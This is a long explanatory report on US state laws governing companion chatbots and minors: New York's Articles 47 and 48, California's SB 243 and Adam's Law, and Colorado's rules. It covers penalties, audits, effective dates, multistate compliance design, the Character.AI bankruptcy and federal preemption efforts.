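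Adam's Law sets its penalty "per affected child" but does not specify whether a fault that lasts 30 days is one violation or 30. The total would also double if a court treated the missing notice and the false claims to be human as separate violations, and triple if the operator had acted intentionally. Colorado's narrow figure is high because its Consumer Protection Act counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction. The state might argue that each day's conversation was a new transaction.

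The SB 243 figures are the least realistic because they would be right only if all 1,000 minors suffered an injury and sued. If ten did, the narrow figure would be $10,000.

If Colorado had kept its earlier rule, the maximum penalty would also have depended on the number of messages. A chatbot that told each minor ten times a day that it was human would have produced 300,000 unlawful outputs. At up to $5,000 each, the penalty could have reached $1.5 billion.

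The laws also treat large and small operators differently, because the penalty depends on the number of minors affected under Adam's Law but not under Article 47. The narrow figure under Adam's Law would fall to $50,000 if the fault affected only ten minors and rise to $5 billion if it affected a million. The penalty under Article 47 would stay at $450,000 in both cases.

All the penalty figures are maximums, and a judge could impose much less. The US Constitution also prohibits excessive fines, so a court would be unlikely to approve $750 million for a short, accidental lapse that hurt nobody. The broad counts may matter more in settlement talks, where an operator has to consider the worst possible result.

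### How violations come to light

Anyone who opens an app can see whether it has an AI notice. An investigator can pose as a teenager and check whether the chatbot flirts. Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a company deleted a photograph taken for an age check or ignored the results of its own safety tests.

California's audits are meant to find hidden problems like these. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot needs its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before its public release if that is later, and another every two years after that. A major update also needs an audit before release if the operator's risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The operator writes that assessment and has a reason to find no increase, because that finding avoids an audit.

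The auditor must get access to the documents it reasonably needs, though the operator can restrict copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The report must describe how the company tested its safeguards and any material departures from the law. The operator must then:

- send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days
- post a high-level summary on its website within 90 days
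- keep the full report for as long as the chatbot is in use, plus five years

The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause and use it in a lawsuit, but must otherwise keep it confidential, so the public has to rely mostly on a summary the company wrote. GovBuddy's summary of the law mentions an annual public report by the attorney general on the audits, but the final statute does not require one.

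The rules for auditors depend on another California bill, AB 1405. If it does not take effect by January 1, 2027, Adam's Law requires an outside auditor who has no financial interest in the operator and whose fee does not depend on the result. The lead auditor must also certify the results under penalty of perjury. If AB 1405 does take effect by then, a version of the audit section without these rules applies instead, presumably because AB 1405 would regulate auditors itself.

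Even a strict audit will miss much of the market at first, because many businesses that specialize in companion chatbots are probably small enough to be exempt until 2032.

Complaints can reveal problems much sooner. New York's attorney general must run a website where the public can report suspected violations of Article 48. California's attorney general must set up a similar system by January 1, 2028, and operators there that allow children to use their chatbots must also give outsiders a way to report dangers to them. But a lonely 14-year-old who enjoys a chatbot's flattery is unlikely to report it, so parents, teachers and researchers may have to.

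Colorado relies more on operators' annual reports. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft defines an "alert" as any time an operator learns of a possible violation, whether from a complaint or its own monitoring. If the final rules require operators to report their alerts, the attorney general will learn about problems that no user complained of. As with crisis referrals, though, a high number of alerts may only mean that an operator monitors carefully.

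### Should users be able to sue?

An attorney general can investigate a pattern across thousands of users and stop it before anyone is hurt. The office can also choose not to pursue a trivial mistake that a private lawyer might turn into a lawsuit. But it has limited staff and many other laws to enforce, and a new attorney general may not care about chatbots. The office also doesn't have to take a case, even when a family's child has died.

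Private lawsuits don't depend on those priorities. They also let families obtain internal documents and get money for treatment or other losses, whereas a civil penalty usually goes to the government. Few lawyers would take a case worth $1,000 if SB 243 didn't also award legal fees.

Minimum payments for each violation can add up to a very large sum when many users sue together. A company might settle a weak case or withdraw a useful product to avoid that risk. Adam's Law reduces the risk by requiring actual harm and setting no minimum payment, but this also makes it less useful to a child whose real injury is hard to value in money.

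New York considered a private right of action but left it out of the law. The text of Article 48 contains no explanation. Legislators often drop such a right to win over businesses that would accept a public enforcer but fear class actions, and that may have happened here.

Article 48 still voids contract terms that waive liability for a violation or shift it to users. Such a term could not have stopped the attorney general from suing anyway, so the provision may be left over from a version that let users sue. It does, however, prevent an operator from making its customers reimburse it for a penalty.

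New Yorkers can still bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims. A family could cite a missing crisis protocol as evidence that the operator was careless, but the family would also have to prove that a protocol would probably have prevented the injury. The attorney general can obtain a penalty under Article 47 without proving this.

### The states' lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, only Article 47 and SB 243 were in force, so nobody could yet sue over violations of the other three. The leading state cases against chatbot companies rely on older laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI over harm to children in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also used their consumer protection laws.

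These cases show that a state can act without a chatbot statute, but it must then persuade a court that the company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. That can require evidence about the company's advertising, its internal research and what users understood. Under Article 47, New York could win a penalty by showing that an operator never displayed the required notice, even if all the operator's advertising was honest.

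The older consumer protection laws are more useful when a chatbot causes harm that legislators did not foresee. They can also apply to a company that complied with every duty in the new statutes but lied about how safe its product was. New York, California and Colorado all have general consumer protection laws, so their attorneys general could bring claims under both the old and new laws in one case. The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI won't determine how courts should count violations under the new statutes.

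### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

A large award is worth little if the company cannot pay it. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026, which affects both the families and the states with claims against it.

When a company files for bankruptcy, federal law immediately stops most private lawsuits against it. People with claims must submit them in the bankruptcy case and share what remains after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. Families with injury or wrongful death claims can still have a federal district court decide what those claims are worth, but they might receive only a fraction of a $5 million judgment.

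Garcia and the other families who settled in January may be in a better position, depending on the undisclosed terms of their settlements. If Character.AI had already paid its share, the bankruptcy probably makes little difference to them. If it had not, they are creditors for the unpaid part, though Google and the founders would still owe whatever they promised.

Other families can usually continue to sue companies and people who are not bankrupt. Since the US Supreme Court's 2024 Purdue Pharma decision, a reorganization plan generally cannot release these defendants from claims unless the claimants agree. A family with a strong case against Google may therefore recover more from Google than from Character.AI, but the family would have to prove that Google was legally responsible for the chatbot.

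States have more freedom to continue their cases, because bankruptcy does not usually stop a government from enforcing laws that protect the public. Kentucky can probably still seek an order against unsafe practices and have a court set the amount of a penalty, but it would have to collect the money through the bankruptcy case. If the company liquidates under Chapter 7, penalties rank behind compensation for victims, so a state's fine would not reduce what the families receive.

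A buyer of a bankrupt company's business usually takes it free of earlier claims, so families could not expect the buyer to pay for injuries from before the sale. But if the buyer kept the chatbots running, it would become their operator and be liable for any violations from then on.

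## When does each duty begin, and can one product satisfy every state?

Most of the new duties begin on January 1 or July 1, 2027. One chatbot can satisfy nearly all of them by following the strictest state on each point. The main exception is memory for minors, which probably needs a different setting in New York than in California.

### The calendar

New York's Article 47 took effect first, on November 5, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul followed with an open letter reminding AI companies of their duties (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). The table lists the main dates from then until 2028. It separates the date an act takes effect from the date a section becomes operative because California often postpones parts of an act that is already law.

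| Date | Law | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2025 | New York, Article 47 | In effect | AI notices and crisis protocol |
| January 1, 2026 | California, SB 243 | In effect | AI notices, crisis protocol, rules for known minors |
| May 29, 2026 | Colorado | Signed | None yet |
| September 10, 2026 | California, Adam's Law | Signed | None yet |
| October 28, 2026 | New York, Article 48 | Signed | None yet |
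| January 1, 2027 | New York, Article 48 | In effect | Ban on unsafe features for minors and unchecked users |
| January 1, 2027 | Colorado | In effect | AI notices, crisis protocol, age estimates, rules for minors |
| January 1, 2027 | California, Adam's Law | In effect | Duty to determine age or protect everyone; SB 243's rules for known minors end |
| July 1, 2027 | California, Adam's Law | Operative | Risk assessments, default settings, children's crisis protocol, advertising limits |
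| July 1, 2027 | California, SB 243 | First report | Report to the Office of Suicide Prevention |
| July 1, 2027 | Colorado | First report | Report to the attorney general |
| January 1, 2028 | California, Adam's Law | Deadline | First interface tests; state complaint system |

New Jersey has no date in the table because it has no companion chatbot statute. If its Kids Code Act covers chatbots, the Act's duties begin on September 1, 2027.

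Operators with users in other states face the same two dates. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists January 1, 2027 for Oregon and Washington, and July 1, 2027 for Idaho and Nebraska.

Operators needed to start counting crisis referrals in January 2026 for California's first annual report. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* confirms that annual reporting starts on July 1, 2027, and SB 243 requires the number of crisis referrals in the preceding calendar year. Colorado's draft rules would require 2027 data on the same day, so an operator couldn't send both states the same numbers.

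From July 1, 2027, Adam's Law requires an operator to complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. A company that releases a major update in June can therefore put off the assessment until its next major update. The delay may be only a few months, since companies replace their models often, and the rules on settings and crisis response apply to existing chatbots from July 1 anyway.

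### Does Article 48 start in January or June?

The text printed by the New York State Senate gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date. The Associated Press and LaCasse reported the same date, as did Yanes (2026) in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. However, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny could not reconcile the two dates and warned that an approval memo listed on the Senate's page might change the date in the bill.

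An approval memo is the governor's statement on signing a bill. It cannot change a statute by itself, but it can record a deal with legislators to revise the law later through a "chapter amendment". These deals are common. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Hochul negotiated them for several weeks before signing a batch of bills that December, including one on AI safety.

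A deal of this kind could explain the June date, but there is no sign that the legislature has passed an amendment to Article 48. The legislature is not due to return until January 6, 2027, so unless it holds a special session first, the article will take effect before anyone can postpone it. A later amendment might still excuse noncompliance during the first few weeks, but relying on that would be risky for an operator.

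January 1 is therefore the date to plan for. Operators have only 65 days from the signing to prepare, compared with about seven months in Colorado and nearly ten months for the main duties in Adam's Law.

### California's six-month gap

Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in California's protections for minors. According to the text on GovBuddy, its first section removes SB 243's rules for known minors and sets no date, so the usual January 1 start for new California acts applies. The sections that replace those rules don't become operative until July 1, 2027.

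From January through June 2027, an operator in California will therefore no longer have to:

- tell a known minor that the chatbot is AI, unless a reasonable person would be misled
- remind the minor every three hours to take a break
- take reasonable measures against sexual content for minors under SB 243

Nothing else in the act clearly closes the gap. The section on age has no delayed date, so it starts on January 1, and one of its two options is to give all users the children's protections. But those protections are in sections that start in July, so an operator could choose this option in January and argue that it does not have to provide them until July. A prosecutor could reply that choosing the option makes the protections apply from January. That reading would be odd, because until July an operator that chose to protect everyone would have more duties than one that had identified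 its minors and gave them no protections.

Adam's Law also has a clause preserving duties under other laws, but that clause doesn't keep the old rules in force, because the same act removes them from the other law.

A court might suspect a drafting mistake, but to correct it, the court would have to postpone a deletion that the legislature did not postpone. Legislators could fix the problem with an urgency bill early in 2027, and another 2026 act amending the same section could also change the result.

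The six-month gap may change little of what children see, since operators have already built the reminders and would gain little by removing them. It matters more for lawsuits. If a chatbot engaged a 14-year-old in sexual role-play in March 2027, her family could not sue under SB 243's rule on sexual content or the rule that replaces it. They would have to rely on older law, such as negligence or product liability.

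### One assistant for four states

The design below is for a company that offers the same general-purpose assistant in New York, California, Colorado and New Jersey in September 2027. It assumes that all the laws cover the assistant, that Article 48 has not changed and that Colorado's final rules resemble the August draft.

| Part | Combined design | How the rules fit |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | AI notice always on screen, plus a separate one at the start and at least every three hours; more frequent notices and usage reminders for minors; California's suitability warning | One design satisfies all |
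| Session limits | One hour per session and two hours a day for minors, unless a parent changes them | California's rule satisfies all |
| Age checks | Device signal and age estimate for everyone; a stronger check before any adult features | The rules add up |
| Crisis response | Blocks on harmful content, referral, direct connection to 988, escalation, records and reports | The rules mostly add up; one doubt in New York |
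| Memory for minors | Off by default; a parent can turn it on, but not for personal or health matters in New York | One setting probably can't satisfy all |

The notices are easy to combine because no state prohibits extra ones. The notice at the start would also satisfy New Jersey's bot law if the assistant recommended something to buy. Session limits are just as easy to combine legally, though a teenager in Colorado would get less time than the state's draft would allow.

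Age checks take more work because the company needs a device signal for California, an age estimate for Colorado and a stronger check that users are adults for New York. Starting everyone on the children's version would satisfy New York, but the company might still have to estimate ages in Colorado. If the device signal and the estimate conflict, the safest rule is to treat the user as a minor until they pass a stronger check.

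For crisis response, the company can offer every user a direct connection to 988, which meets California's duty when a child is in imminent danger. It can also follow Colorado's escalation procedures in every state, keep the records California requires, and file each state's report separately.

Even so, the assistant's wording must be chosen carefully in New York. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a Future of Privacy Forum example in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or prohibited flattery. It would be safer to thank the child for mentioning it and give the crisis number.

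Escalation also raises the doubt in the table, because the company must remember some signs of danger to notice the repeated ones that Colorado's draft describes. Article 48's memory rule has no safety exception. The company could have separate software track the risk and signal the assistant only when to show crisis resources, but a court could still decide that the product as a whole had used the information.

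### Where the rules come closest to a conflict

Memory is the only part of the design where following the strictest state's law can break another state's. If the company locks memory off for all minors, it breaks California's rule that a parent must be able to turn it on. But if it lets parents in every state turn memory on, the assistant may break New York's rule, which has no exception for parental consent, by bringing up what a girl said earlier about her parents' divorce.

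The company could try a switch that restores only impersonal memory, such as which algebra topics a pupil has finished. California's law doesn't specify how much memory a parent must be able to restore, so this might satisfy both states. But Article 48 doesn't define "matters personal to the user", and the software would have to sort every remembered detail correctly, so a switch that behaves differently in New York is safer.

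Colorado also makes a single memory setting harder to design because it gives minors their own tools to manage memory, while California lets only a parent change the default. One compromise is to let a child turn memory off but not on, though Colorado's final rules may require more.

These differences don't force a company to break one state's law to obey another's. Each law protects users in its own state, so the company can comply by treating users differently in each state. The differences are a problem only if it insists on one version for everyone.

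New Jersey's A5607 could create a second problem of this kind. Its two-year limit on keeping chat logs exempts only logs that the law requires a company to keep. A company that applied California's three-year period for records of children's crises in every state would keep some New Jersey children's logs a year longer than the bill allows, because California's law doesn't apply to them.

Following the strictest rule in every state can also make a chatbot less safe. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, relayed by Brinsa, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. New York's Article 48 may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. California's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, so the warning would be lawful there. A company that applied New York's rule nationwide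 could leave a child in California without the warning.

### Separate versions, no minors or one national standard

Separate versions by state would keep New York's stricter rules in New York, so a pupil in California could still ask the assistant for its opinion of her essay. The main difficulty is knowing where users are. Article 48 depends on a user's physical location, so a boy who lives in Jersey City and goes to school in Manhattan could have the assistant's memory feature at home but not at school. His internet address may not show which state he is in, and getting a precise location from his phone means collecting more data about a child. The company would also have to test each version again after every update.

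In California, barring minors removes most of the duties in Adam's Law, including the risk assessments and audits, but the operator must still determine users' ages. A ban helps less in New York, where the operator must check an adult's age before providing restricted features even if it bans children. A ban may also require more checks than a restricted version would, because a company that wants to keep children out has to check everyone before giving them access. With a restricted version, it needs to apply New York's stronger check only to adults who want the full product.

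A ban would also take away tools that many teenagers use for schoolwork. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council warned in May 2026 that New York's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology. The law doesn't require a ban, since it allows a restricted version, but a company might still exclude minors to avoid the risk of a penalty of up to $25,000 for a violation.

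An operator that applied one standard nationwide would not have to locate users and would have fewer versions to test. It would also extend New York's restrictions to people in states that never adopted them. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the operator's choice as removing the restricted features for New York users or establishing that someone who wants them is an adult. Under a national standard, a 50-year-old in Texas would also have to choose between a limited assistant and an age check.

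A company that used one design would still need different evidence for California and New York. Brinsa points out that California's law gives a company a process to follow, while New York's depends on what the chatbot says. The company would need risk assessments and audit records for California, and for New York it would need to test whether the assistant ever flatters a child.

The best approach for a general assistant is probably to use the same notices, crisis response and age system everywhere, but apply New York's restrictions on memory and opinions only to users in New York. The shared features inconvenience users little, and the states' rules on them are easy to combine.

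### What operators have done so far

The large companies have mostly made changes for all their users rather than state by state. Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited those users to two hours of chat a day and reduced the limit as the deadline approached. Article 47 took effect during those weeks but has no special rules for minors, so the lawsuits and public pressure more likely explain the change.

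OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and built a separate experience for them. On September 29, 2025, it introduced parental controls, including options to turn off memory and set quiet hours. In January 2026, it began rolling out software that predicts whether a user is under 18 and, if so, applies extra protections. Adults mistakenly classified as minors can verify their age, for example with a selfie.

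This is close to what the newer laws require. OpenAI's original controls left memory on until a parent turned it off, whereas California will require it to be off until a parent turns it on. New York might accept age prediction as a reasonable method, but OpenAI would also have to offer users another method and withhold the restricted features from everyone until it had checked their age.

Meta took a middle course in January 2026, announcing that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. The suspension covers the products most obviously designed as companions, but Article 48's definition is broad enough to cover the assistant too.

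Anthropic already limited its Claude app to adults. In December 2025 it described disabling accounts it confirmed belonged to minors, including after users mentioned being under 18 in a conversation. This may satisfy a law based on actual knowledge, but it would not satisfy Article 48 for a user who never mentions age, because the company must check that person's age before Claude offers them an opinion.

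These decisions all came before California and New York enacted their second laws. They show that companies will change a product nationwide when the change suits most of their users. Companies have less reason to apply New York's ban on opinions and personal memory nationwide, because doing so would make an assistant less useful to millions of people outside the state.

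## What has the federal government done about chatbots and state AI laws?

Congress has passed no law on companion chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has studied them, and the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would make chatbots disclose that they are AI. President Donald Trump's administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, but none of its measures had overridden a chatbot law in New York, California or Colorado by December 5, 2026.

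### The FTC's inquiry into companions

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Google's parent Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The commission asked how the companies earn money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children and enforce age limits.

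The FTC's inquiry covers many of the same things that state laws regulate, but it only required companies to answer questions. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It does not appear to have published any findings on companion chatbots so far.

Two CBS News articles link the commission's latest investigation to public concern about the risks of AI more generally, not to companionship: *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (September 2026) and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).

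The FTC can already sue a chatbot company that deceives its customers, and it enforces a federal law that protects the privacy of children under 13. Neither power amounts to a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves or refer suicidal users to help.

### The bills on minors and chatbots

Three bills have advanced furthest. The CHATBOT Act's entries below describe the bill as introduced, which the committee may have changed.

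| Bill | Main chatbot duties | Last recorded action | Clause on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Disclose that the user is talking to AI | House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29, 2026 | Lets states adopt stronger safeguards |
| GUARD Act | Bar minors from AI companions; verify ages; disclose AI status | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on April 30, 2026 and reported it on May 11 | Spares state laws "at least as protective" of users |
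| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts for children under 13; parental consent for teenagers; no targeted ads to either | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on August 5, 2026 | Overrides only conflicting state laws; allows "greater protection to children" |

The GUARD Act, the strictest bill, passed committee unanimously (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The reported text from the U.S. Congress would require companies to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. Companies could not accept a typed birth date as proof and would have to repeat the check periodically.

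The ban could affect general assistants as well as apps like Character.AI. The bill defines AI companions to include chatbots that simulate emotional interaction and take part in exchanges "involving emotional disclosures from the user". An assistant that comforts a 16-year-old after a breakup might meet that definition.

Other duties in the GUARD Act apply to nearly all public chatbots, whatever the user's age. A chatbot would have to state at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and could never claim to be human or a licensed professional. The committee removed a requirement to repeat the notice every 30 minutes. It also raised the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. A company could face a criminal fine of the same size per offense if it knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or induced them to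 attempt suicide.

The *CHATBOT Act* (2026), by U.S. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, would leave most decisions to parents. Through a family account, a parent could limit a child's time, turn off notifications, set how long the chatbot remembers things and read every conversation. These settings would start at the most protective option. A teenager whose parent consented to an ordinary account but did not create a family account would have to keep those defaults.

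This would give teenagers with family accounts much less privacy than California's Adam's Law, under which an operator may alert a parent if it finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm. But the CHATBOT Act would not require age checks. Its duties would depend on whether a company knows a user's age or should have known it from the circumstances. It would also cover only services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot, so a social network with a chatbot as an extra feature could argue that it is exempt.

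The Senate Commerce Committee voted unanimously to advance the CHATBOT Act, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. All twelve state companion chatbot laws require a crisis protocol, but neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act as introduced would.

The chatbot rule is a small part of the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the package omits the language overriding state AI laws that many Senate Republicans and technology companies wanted. Supporters describe the package as a federal minimum that states can exceed, but 44 state attorneys general, including New York's Letitia James, warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections.

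According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, several senators have called the House package "toothless", and the Commerce Committee advanced four competing proposals in August. The House package leaves out a duty, central to the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, for platforms to design their products with children's safety as a primary consideration.

Senators have introduced at least two more bills. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June to set broad rules on child safety, privacy and parental control. In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens.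 Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Neither bill seems to have advanced as far as the other three.

### How the state-law clauses would work

All three leading bills leave room for stricter state laws, but their wording could still make some of those laws harder to defend. The CHATBOT Act allows states to give "greater protection to children" but defines a child as someone under 13. A state rule protecting a 15-year-old would therefore have to rely on the act's more general statement that it overrides only laws that conflict with it.

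One such conflict would be with Adam's Law. When the CHATBOT Act took effect, a company would have to close the account of any known child without a family account and immediately delete the child's data. But if the company had told a California parent that the child was in imminent danger, Adam's Law would bar it from deleting the account and require it to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

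The GUARD Act's test of whether a state law is "at least as protective" is hard to apply when two laws protect children in different ways. Adam's Law lets minors use companions under strict default settings, which is less protective than the GUARD Act's ban on companions for minors. But Adam's Law also requires a crisis protocol for general assistants and other chatbots that minors could still use under the ban. A company could comply with both by barring minors from companions and following Adam's Law for its other chatbots.

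### The moratorium that the Senate removed

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The bill had no exception for child safety. New York had enacted Article 47 that same month, and the bill would probably have blocked the law before it took effect.

The Senate tied the restriction to federal broadband money instead. Senators Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version that exempted children's online safety laws unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have greatly weakened the exemption, since a chatbot company could have argued that age checks or a crisis protocol were too burdensome. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Republican leaders tried and failed to add similar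 language to the annual defense bill late that year.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, less than two weeks after that second attempt collapsed. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law by itself. This one set several agencies to work:

- The Justice Department was to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
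- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
- States with laws on that list were to lose access to part of the money in BEAD, a federal program that extends broadband service. Agencies were also to consider adding conditions to other grants.
- The FTC was to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers.
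- White House advisers were to draft a bill for a single national standard.

The order tells the advisers not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, but this exemption applies only to the draft bill. The instructions on lawsuits, the list and broadband money don't contain it, so the Justice Department could challenge Adam's Law without violating the order.

The exemption would also fit some chatbot laws better than others. New York's Article 48 and Adam's Law are mainly about minors. Article 47 protects both adults and children, so an official could argue that it is not a child safety law.

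| Federal measure | Treatment of child safety | Use against the four states by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | No exemption in the order | Federal suit over Colorado's 2024 AI Act; no known suit over a chatbot law |
| Commerce Department list | No exemption in the order | No known listing of a chatbot law |
| Conditions on broadband money | No exemption in the order | No known loss of money over a chatbot law |
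| White House legislative framework | Would spare general laws that protect children | None; a proposal to Congress |
| FTC policy statement | Not its subject | Names Colorado's 2024 AI Act; still a proposal |

### What followed the order

Colorado has faced the most federal pressure of the four states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and that the state replaced the act before any court ruled. The dispute was mainly about discrimination in automated decisions, not chatbots. The governor signed the Chatbot Safety Act 15 days after the replacement, which suggests that the suits did not deter the state from all AI regulation.

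It is hard to know how much the lawsuits influenced the rewrite. Colorado had already postponed the 2024 act in August 2025, before the executive order, and businesses in the state had objected to the act from the start.

The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was due in March 2026. It is unclear whether the department ever published one, and Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's main federal moves does not mention it. The order ties the loss of broadband funds to the list. Those funds are what remains after states have paid to build networks, about $20 billion nationwide. The threat of losing its share could persuade a state that was counting on the money more than a lawsuit it expected to win.

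The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It recommended some protections for children, including age assurance and features to reduce the risk of self-harm. It also urged Congress to let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. That exception is narrower than the executive order's exemption for child safety. A law written for chatbots, such as Adam's Law, is arguably not generally applicable, so a bill based on the framework might override it.

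The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on its policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots' answers, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The FTC argues in the statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had repealed that version of the act by then. The argument would not fit well with a notice that a chatbot is not human, since the notice is true.

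EPIC, the privacy group behind New Jersey's A5607, has opposed each of these steps. Its director, Alan Butler, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and the group told the FTC that the agency has no such authority either.

Federal pressure has not stopped states from passing companion chatbot laws. Of the twelve states with these laws, only New York and California had one when President Trump signed the order, and the other ten followed in 2026. The pressure may have led some of them to write weaker laws, but that is hard to establish from the outside.

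### Congress in December 2026

None of the chatbot bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't. The defense bill is the most likely to carry late additions. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that a package of changes to the Senate's version included a measure letting more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. She did not mention a chatbot bill among the additions.

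Senators Hawley and Richard Durbin also introduced a bill in November that would stop companies from using their terms of service to force cases about children harmed online into private arbitration. Its wording seems broad enough to help a family suing a chatbot company, but it came only weeks before the session ended.

Congress is also considering bills on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals:

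- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised version of November 2026
- Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies

Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

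The FRONTIER Act shows how far the debate has moved. In June, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft applied to laws on AI development, so it would probably have left most rules for chatbot operators in place.

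Their later bill, H.R. 9925, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it exempts protections for minors. Without that exemption, a company might have used the bill to challenge the risk assessments and audits in Adam's Law. In November, Trahan published a revision that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

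At least one recent proposal, however, would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a draft by Senate negotiators that combined such a clause with a duty of care for AI companies. The clause's effect on chatbot laws would depend on its exceptions. The draft does not seem to have become a formal bill with that clause.

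A federal law that overrides state AI laws will be harder to pass after Democrats take control of the House in January. The Senate and the White House could still demand one in return for something House Democrats want, such as stronger federal rules to protect children.

### The case for one national rule

The Trump administration, much of the technology industry and some business groups want a single national standard. The executive order's main reasons are that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for startups, that some state laws require biased or untruthful output, and that some states in effect regulate businesses outside their borders.

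The first reason is strongest for chatbots. If a lawyer charged $10,000 to work out what each state's law requires, twelve states would cost $120,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a two-person company might not be able to. The company would also have to repeat part of the work whenever a state amended its law.

The risk of a patchwork of state chatbot laws is easy to exaggerate, because most bills never become law and the twelve state companion laws share the same two basic duties. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could lead to a patchwork that complicates compliance and fails to protect children.

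There does not seem to be a reliable estimate of what the differences between chatbot laws cost. The nearest well-known figure comes from another ITIF study, *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), which estimated that separate privacy laws in all 50 states could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year.

We can learn very little about chatbots from that figure, because privacy laws apply to a huge range of businesses that hold customer data and companion laws apply only to chatbot operators. The estimate also assumes that every state passes a law. An operator can meet most of the existing chatbot rules with one design, so a twelfth law costs much less to follow than the first.

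The argument about borders is more persuasive. If a company gives everyone its New York version to avoid locating users, a parent in Texas could lose a feature because of New York legislators they can't vote for. A national rule would at least come from people they helped elect.

A uniform national rule can still be strict. The GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors would be uniform if Congress also barred states from adding to it, and it would be stricter than Adam's Law in that respect. A federal floor would not satisfy companies that want a single standard, because each state could still go further.

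### The case for state action

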